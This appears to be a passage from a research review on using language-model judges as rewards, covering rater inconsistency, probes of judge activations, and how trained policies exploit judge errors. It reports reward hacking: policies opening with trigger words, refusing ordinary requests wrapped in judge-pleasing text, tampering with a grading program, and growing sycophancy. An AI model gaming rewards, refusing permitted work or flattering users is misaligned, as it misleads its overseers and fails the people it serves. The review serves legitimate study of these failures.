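The agency and communion pattern also appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, even before any instruction tuning. To find the largest differences between two language models, the team computed for each token

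½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the first model's probability for the token and q the second's. The first factor keeps rare tokens from dominating. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the result is 0.3 × log 5 = 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of 0.00000001 and 0.000001 has a much larger ratio but a result close to zero. With the real probabilities of two small models, "Freedom" came out at the Llama end of the list, and "Love" came second from last, behind only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with size.

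The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. With around 100,000 preferences from another dataset, it largely disappeared. In an exploratory test, that amount of data didn't close the gap between either model and Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma.

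This experiment doesn't need right answers because it compares models with one another. It can show that two models favour different values, but not which model's values are better. The team didn't test prompted judges, but a judge's verdict comes from the same kind of token probabilities, so two judges with the same constitution could plausibly favour different answers when the constitution leaves room for interpretation.

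### Where every method stalls near 57%

*JudgeBreak*, a paper listed on the ICML 2026 website, compared probes with reward models and a GPT-5.4 judge in 95 settings, including creative writing, safety and comparisons in ten languages. Probes on the activations of Qwen3 32B picked the preferred text in 78.1% of pairs on average, while the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge reached 70.1%. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so a few large wins account for much of their lead.

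The largest gap was on creative writing that experts had rated on 14 qualities. Probes agreed with the experts 96% of the time and reward models only 11–15%. Reversing the reward models' choices between pairs would raise their agreement to 85–89%, so they distinguished the two kinds of writing but preferred the kind the experts considered worse. The probes had an advantage because they learned from the experts' labels which kind counted as good.

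When annotators disagreed about quality, all the methods scored near chance. They reached at most 57% on PRISM, a set of ratings from people in many countries, and on creativity judgments from Chatbot Arena. Disagreement alone can produce such a ceiling. If 57% of people prefer one answer in every pair, and each label comes from one person drawn at random, a method that always identifies the majority's choice will match 57% of the labels. Two people drawn at random would agree on only 51% of pairs.

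The same ceiling could arise in different ways. The raters might belong to two groups with firm and opposite views, in which case a probe given each rater's group could score close to 100%. Or they might have no settled view and answer almost at random, so more information about them wouldn't help. The labels might also depend on some quality that none of the methods detects. To find out which explanation applies, researchers need to ask the same people the same questions more than once.

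Some evidence suggests that annotators fall into stable groups. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) trained models to predict individual annotators' moral labels and found recurring types. Some annotators gave moral labels often, some gave them cautiously, and others leaned towards either virtue or vice. Because the disagreement between annotators follows these patterns, it can't all be noise.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

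Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Other studies found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having "90% survival" than when it is described as having "10% mortality".

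The team looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of human feedback. In PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure for similar prompts was about 36%, although some of those prompts differed in meaning. Among pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

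They sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM exchanges by likely cause:

| Type of answer | Share of the 44 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | 57% | A greeting and its reply scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person builds one on the spot | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the task went wrong | 9% | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
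| Genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages cover only ratings that changed by 15 points or more, and the classification relies on the researchers' reading of each case. Still, the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges were all non-attitudes, while those about values were mostly constructed preferences. This suggests that people bring real considerations to value questions, but which ones they weigh can change from one day to the next.

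Leaving out the less consistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority's harm classification on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels too permissive. A ceiling effect could explain some of the difference, because a person who gives every prompt the maximum score of 100 will look perfectly consistent. The team doesn't claim that filtering out inconsistent raters improves reward models, which nobody has yet tested.

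A probe fitted to labels like these may learn to predict what people say when asked in a certain way. Its errors could then reflect unstable labels instead of missing knowledge in the judge. Asking raters again won't catch every problem, because raters with stable preferences may still be answering different questions. For example, one may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting.

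### Whose judgment the label records

Even with perfectly stable raters, a developer must decide whose answers count. Coyne's three roles for raters call for handling disagreement differently. In a hypothetical case based on one of his examples, 60% of people think it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music.

If the raters' role is to extend the designers' views, the right label is the designers' answer, and the designers may overrule the 60%. If raters provide evidence about community standards, the label should be 0.6, because the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. If raters have authority as a representative sample, the developer needs a fair procedure for settling disagreements, and majority rule is the usual starting point. A probe that outputs 0.95 for "offensive" would match the result of a majority vote but would be badly wrong as an estimate of community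 opinion.

Coyne adds that vague instructions leave annotators to choose their own role. If they are told only to make sure that answers are harmless, one may apply company policy, another a personal standard and a third the community's standard. Some of the disagreement that limits a probe may therefore come from the labelling instructions.

He analyses Constitutional AI as a mixture in which developers extend their own views by writing the principles, while the judge supplies evidence from its pretraining data about how words like "ethical" apply. This evidence may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. The authority role is harder to hand over to a model, because a developer can learn what a representative panel thinks from a judge that accurately predicts how it would vote, but the panel itself hasn't decided anything.

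### Three meanings of "what the judge knows about values"

With no agreed answer, researchers can score a probe only against some group's labels. A successful probe is then compatible with at least three accounts of what the judge represents:

| What the judge may represent | Example | Evidence that would favour this account |
|---|---|---|
| What people approve of | Most people think an act is wrong | The reading tracks the share of people who approve, whatever viewpoint the prompt specifies |
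| Several groups' views at once | Liberals accept an act and conservatives reject it | The reading changes with the viewpoint in the prompt |
| A leaning of the model's own | Freedom ranks above love | The leaning appears without any stated viewpoint, persists under rewording and differs between models |

A judge may contain all three. The best evidence for several views at once comes from *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026). They fitted probes for morality in Llama 3.1 8B, without giving it a persona, using uncontroversial actions such as honestly calling in sick or lying about being sick. Then they told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes to contested actions on topics such as abortion and gun ownership.

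The probes were about 99% accurate on the uncontroversial actions without a persona, and accuracy stayed high with either persona. On the contested actions that conservatives were expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. The shift also appeared in a type of probe whose features were chosen using only the model's representations of words such as "virtuous" and "wicked", without labelled actions. GPT-5-mini predicted which side would endorse each action, so these labels are hypotheses about partisans' views, not survey results.

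The personas also changed how concepts relate inside the model. Without a persona, whether a word leaned liberal or conservative had almost no relation to whether it leaned good or bad (a correlation of 0.02). Liberal words tended to lean good under the liberal persona (0.75), and conservative words did under the conservative persona (0.79). These shifts resembled the differences between simpler language models that the team had trained separately on liberal and conservative texts, with an average correlation of 0.64 across eight larger models.

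With no persona, the probes rated most of the liberal positions acceptable, and the model tended to endorse them in its answers, so it also has a default leaning. But one short instruction reversed the probes' reading, which makes it hard to treat the default as the model's real view and the persona's view as a disguise.

### Is there something definite to elicit?

The evidence for a definite answer is strong for norms that most people share. ICM recovers these norms without human labels, and Kozlowski and colleagues' probes recover them under opposing personas. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn during pretraining to separate moral categories much as human labels do, and describes their structure as "isomorphic to human judgment". The agency and communion results suggest that some leanings on less settled questions are also stable, since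 they recur across model sizes within a family and persist through much preference training.

On contested questions, the evidence points the other way. It includes the reversals under personas and the misplaced confidence that Canavan and colleagues found in unsupervised methods. On a measure where 50% means equal confidence in political value claims and in maths, none reached 60%. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that in dilemmas that set one value against another, activations encode "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment", so a judge asked to choose between honesty and kindness may have no hidden verdict for a probe to find.

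A model may also contain information that has little influence on its verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of 14 models indicated whether a case concerned morality or some other standard, even when the models hadn't been asked about this. This information affected the models' judgments of good or bad by only a few per cent.

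The two positions are easier to reconcile once the prompt specifies a viewpoint. These models seem to have a quite definite representation of what a conservative or a liberal would say about gun ownership, even if they have no definite representation of what is right. A developer who wants to elicit values on a contested question therefore has to choose a viewpoint first, and neither a probe nor a search for coherent labels can make that choice.

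None of these experiments directly measures the internal-output gap for a contested value. *JudgeBreak* compares probes on one model with verdicts from others, and Kozlowski and colleagues' probe readings largely agreed with the model's answers under each persona. A direct test would give one judge a constitution with a stated viewpoint and collect labels from people who hold that viewpoint and answer the same way when asked again. It would then compare both the judge's verdicts and a probe of its activations with those labels on the same pairs.

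## What training on verdicts does to the trained model

A judge can give many bad verdicts and still train a good policy. With the best prompt for judging summaries that Lee and colleagues tried, the judge disagreed with human raters on 22% of pairs, even though the raters had been confident about these pairs. People still liked the resulting policy as much as one trained on human labels.

That experiment, first published in 2023, remains the main evidence that verdicts can be good enough. The judge was the large PaLM 2 model, and the policy was the extra-small one. A reward model trained on the judge's labels provided the reward. Human evaluators then compared both trained policies with the starting policy.

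| What people decided | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
| Answer more helpful than the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| Answer harmless (64% for the starting policy) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators chose the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Training with a judge the same size as the policy worked nearly as well as training with the large one, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting policy 68% of the time.

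Both kinds of training made answers longer, which may have impressed the evaluators, but both policies still beat the starting policy after a correction for length. On another dataset, neither kind of feedback brought a meaningful improvement after the same correction. The evaluators could also miss the same errors as the people whose labels served as the standard, so the experiment can't rule out that both policies learned to write answers that only look good.

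An improvement after training isn't always evidence that the reward was informative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard maths test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the test questions were in the Qwen model's pretraining data.

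### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong and makes random mistakes, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap between them is 0.7, where a perfect judge would give 1. In general the gap is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

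While J is positive, the reward still favours right answers, and random mistakes mainly slow learning. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested these error rates in maths training. One of its corrections subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides by 0.7, which restores the average reward to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The corrected runs came close to runs with perfect rewards. Even without a correction, policies can tolerate a lot of random error. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions.

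Systematic errors behave differently if the policy can trigger them. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and it flatters the user in 5% of its answers, right and wrong alike. The judge makes only one kind of mistake, which is to accept every flattering answer. A flattering answer then earns 1, and a plain one earns 0.5 on average. As in Young's formal model, let each update multiply the probability of an answer by the exponential of its reward times a constant, here 0.1. The odds of flattery then grow by about 5% per update. If the policy gets no better at the task in the meantime, this happens:

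| Updates | Answers that flatter | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 30 | 19% | 19% |
| 60 | 51% | 51% |
| 120 | 96% | 96% |

A developer who tested this judge before training would find that it accepted only 5% of wrong answers. If those errors had been random, flattery would have earned no extra reward on average. Chance would have favoured flattery in some batches and plain answers in others, and the effects would mostly have cancelled. Over 120 updates, equal nudges in the same direction add up to 120 times the size of one, while independent nudges in random directions typically add up to about 11 times, the square root of 120.

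Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced both patterns by deliberately adding errors to a reward. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, so a program could check every answer. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the reward also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and stalled at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy started writing code-like text and making up the code's output.

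The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one comparison, a reward that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer only hindered the policy, while a reward with a lower error rate but lopsided errors made it collapse. The outcomes depended more on how often the untrained policy produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger brought. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy never exploited it.

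*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that errors from model-based graders are "neither uniform nor independent". According to Gupta and Joshi, training in that study stalled at a reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader and reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Some systematic errors, such as a bias towards whichever answer comes first, are harmless because the policy can't exploit them. In a coding experiment in the survey, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems didn't change.

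### Where the judge's score and other measures part

Three studies from 2026 trained policies on a language model's scores and compared the reward with a second measure of quality. They are *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues), *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues), and the work by Wang and colleagues discussed earlier, which models the judge's score as the sum of quality, bias and noise.

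| Study | Judge and reward | Policy | Second measure | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5 27B, rubric score plus a planted bonus | Qwen3 4B | The same score without the bonus | Between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, never in two |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, weighted share of criteria met | Qwen2.5 7B | Panel of three leading models; HealthBench, a medical test | HealthBench score peaks at step 200 while the reward keeps rising |
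| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, same reward | Qwen2.5 7B | The same | No split under the rubric, but the panel prefers the starting model when it grades without one |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B to 14B without reasoning, expected score from 0 to 9 | Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b | By the end of training, for every policy |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B with reasoning, same reward | The same | gpt-oss-120b, then reading by hand | gpt-oss-120b's scores keep rising, but reading shows bad answers |

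These studies mostly use another model as the second measure. Mahmoud's team checked their panel against medical and science experts and found agreement in the range that human graders reach with one another, which gives some independent reason to trust the panel's decisions.

Wang and colleagues added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, so they could tell when the policy had found the bias. The runs' scores diverged earlier when the feature was already more common in the policy's good answers. On the instruction-following task, the favoured words had slightly higher odds of appearing in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones (an odds ratio of 1.09), and the scores diverged at step 116. For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53 and the scores diverged at step 478. This fits the covariance rule in Young's model.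 A policy trained for quality also produces more of whatever accompanies quality, so it encounters the bonus sooner.

On HealthBench, an outside test, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But some of the affected policies barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general, model-graded benchmark, so a developer who relied on it could have missed the damage.

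### A weak judge and an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the errors an inexpensive judge makes on its own, with none planted. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a three-member panel on 82.9% of medical criteria. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last check and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so a growing part of the policy's new reward came from the judge's errors.

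About a third of these errors came from criteria with two parts. If a criterion requires an answer to name a drug interaction and explain why it is dangerous, the judge might give credit for the name alone. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often, and the share of its new credits that were wrong did not rise during training. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end of the run, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The team ran each configuration only once, but the pattern with the weak judge also appeared in policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

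Even with the stronger judge, the medical policy got worse in ways that the rubric didn't cover. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it graded overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Over 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

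This is an unusually clear case of a reward failing to reflect what the judge models know. A different prompt was enough to show, without a probe, that the panel's models could tell the trained policy's answers were worse overall. Their verdicts under the rubric didn't reflect this, but those verdicts weren't mistaken in the usual sense, since they followed the criteria. A judge that follows instructions better would therefore not help, and the developer would have to change the criteria.

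Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In their four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time. It can't detect a bad rubric because it only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given.

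### Judges that reason, and a second judge that fails too

Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Most policies trained against judges that answered directly eventually earned the highest possible reward, but gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Using a larger judge only delayed the decline.

Both scores rose with judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's own written reasoning, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusals with text that made judges rate them highly. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them followed this strategy. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. With GPT-4.1 judging Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, the policy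 scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3.

The team rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target these answers, but it still didn't mark them down. Refusing to write a simple essay is an obvious fault, so gpt-oss-120b may well have represented it in its activations. The researchers didn't examine the activations, and the verdicts alone don't show whether the model missed the fault or represented it without marking the answers down.

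A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers did little to predict how the policy it trained would turn out. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely (0.878) than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (0.859), but the policies they trained were very different. Gupta and Joshi find only a coarse relationship in other studies. In one, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, and those with 92% or more improved it. In another, a checker far more accurate than its rival raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

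One likely reason is that the answers change. In an experiment without training, a model checking answers rejected 68% of the wrong ones from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes a related problem, the poor generalisation of reward models trained on AI labels, partly to shifting answers and noisy labels.

The firmest evidence comes from mathematics, where the judge's reward can be checked against the correct answer rather than another opinion. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the reward from a judge fine-tuned to check answers began to outpace true accuracy near step 450. In another study with a yes-or-no judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted.

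### Where sycophancy enters training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models flatter because the judges and raters behind their reward favour flattery. It used three open models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The models went through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then preference training. Two of the three then had a last stage of reinforcement learning on rewards from checkable tasks.

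The team tested three models for sycophancy in three ways: whether a model drops a correct answer when a user objects, whether it agrees with a user's stated opinions, and whether it protects a user's self-image when giving advice. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

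The training data support the same conclusion. The researchers found a direction associated with sycophancy in each model's activations and measured how strongly different datasets activated it. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets. The models also trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The researchers acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused sycophancy.

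Their figures on opinions allow the reward a larger role than the summary suggests. The table gives the percentage of answers that agree with the user.

| Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

A model with no leaning towards the user would score 50 on this test, so it makes sense to measure from there. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42.0 after preference training. The first distance is 83% of the second, whereas comparing the raw scores gives 92%. OLMo 3 had reached 68% of its final distance above neutral by the end of fine-tuning, most of it already present after pretraining. Its largest rise, 11.7 points, came in the last stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers couldn't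 trace that rise to the data because developers release only prompts and rewards for this stage.

Other findings also give reason not to rule out the reward as a cause of sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, so the labels did favour sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from leading commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training. If the reward in that training favoured flattery, a model fine-tuned on their answers could pick up the flattery by imitation, even though it came originally from the other models' reward.

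The study bears only indirectly on judges. Its preference stages used fixed pairs of answers, so the policy could not learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during training. But the study does mean that a sycophantic policy isn't enough evidence that the judge is at fault, so developers should test the starting model first. Meta's experiment with social harmony instructions used a comparison with a neutral judge for this purpose, and most of the inappropriate agreement also appeared under the neutral judge.

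### What developers report about their own rewards

Companies rarely publish experiments in which they change one reward and nothing else, so their self-reported accounts of large models lack controls.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update led the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

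The new reward came from people, so the episode is poor evidence against model judges. OpenAI didn't specify whether people or models produced the primary signal. If a model did, its verdicts were restraining flattery that human ratings encouraged. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no training runs that isolated the effect of each change. It also reported that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. By its own account, its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

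DeepSeek instead trained its R1 reasoning model on rewards from fixed rules, partly because these are harder to exploit than a model's judgment. Gupta and Joshi consider this sound where answers can be checked, though rules have faults too and often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. For open-ended tasks, *AdvancedIF* kept a model as judge, added criteria against the tricks observed earlier, and reports that this was enough. The answers that Liu and colleagues found are a reason for caution about such reports, because the added instructions failed in that case even though the scores alone would have suggested success.

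OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A grader that can't read the reasoning can't directly reward it for sounding good, so the reasoning remains more useful as evidence of what the model was doing. Training on the answers may still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. But the grader can't take account of a failure mentioned only in the reasoning.

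### Rewarding a probe's reading of the judge

If a developer computed the reward from a probe on the judge's activations instead of its verdict, the policy could learn from information that the verdict doesn't reflect. With a good probe, training would discourage a flattering answer that the judge scores highly but represents as wrong.

Using a probe fixes only the expression loss, where the judge represents a fault but its verdict doesn't reflect it. A probe can't help with a fault the judge doesn't represent, such as a failed test it was never shown. It also wouldn't have made up for the incomplete rubrics Mahmoud's team used if the team had fitted the probe to labels based on those rubrics.

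There is little direct evidence. Mukherjee and Sitaram's policies learned more from probe labels than from verdicts, but the researchers labelled a fixed set of answers before training began, so the policies could not adapt to the probe. Macijauskas did use a probe's output as the reward during training, on questions with known answers.

A related method uses the policy's activations instead of the judge's. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and Tang in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, learned to pass coding tasks by tampering with the program that graded it, and did so in 99.9% of its attempts. Wu and Tang found a direction in the model's activations associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward signal for attempts that scored high on it. Tampering fell to 24.9% of attempts, and the share of problems solved properly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The study covered only one kind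 of exploit.

Like any other reward, a probe's reading may stop tracking quality once a policy trains on it. Researchers fit the probe to answers that exist before training, and the policy then writes different ones. The features that produce a high reading may accompany good answers at the start but not at step 1,000. As with the judges in these experiments, a low error rate on the original answers does not guarantee that the probe will stay accurate during training.

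The developer can therefore use the probe's reading either as part of the reward or only as a check. Including it in the reward can train the policy on something the verdict leaves out, but makes the reading less trustworthy as a check. If the reading stays out of the reward, the developer can use it to detect when the judge's verdicts and its internal assessment are diverging, and can then stop the run or send those answers to people. OpenAI's decision to keep the chain of thought from its graders involves the same trade-off. Whether or not the reading is part of the reward, someone has to compare the policy's latest answers with labels that come from neither the verdict nor the probe.
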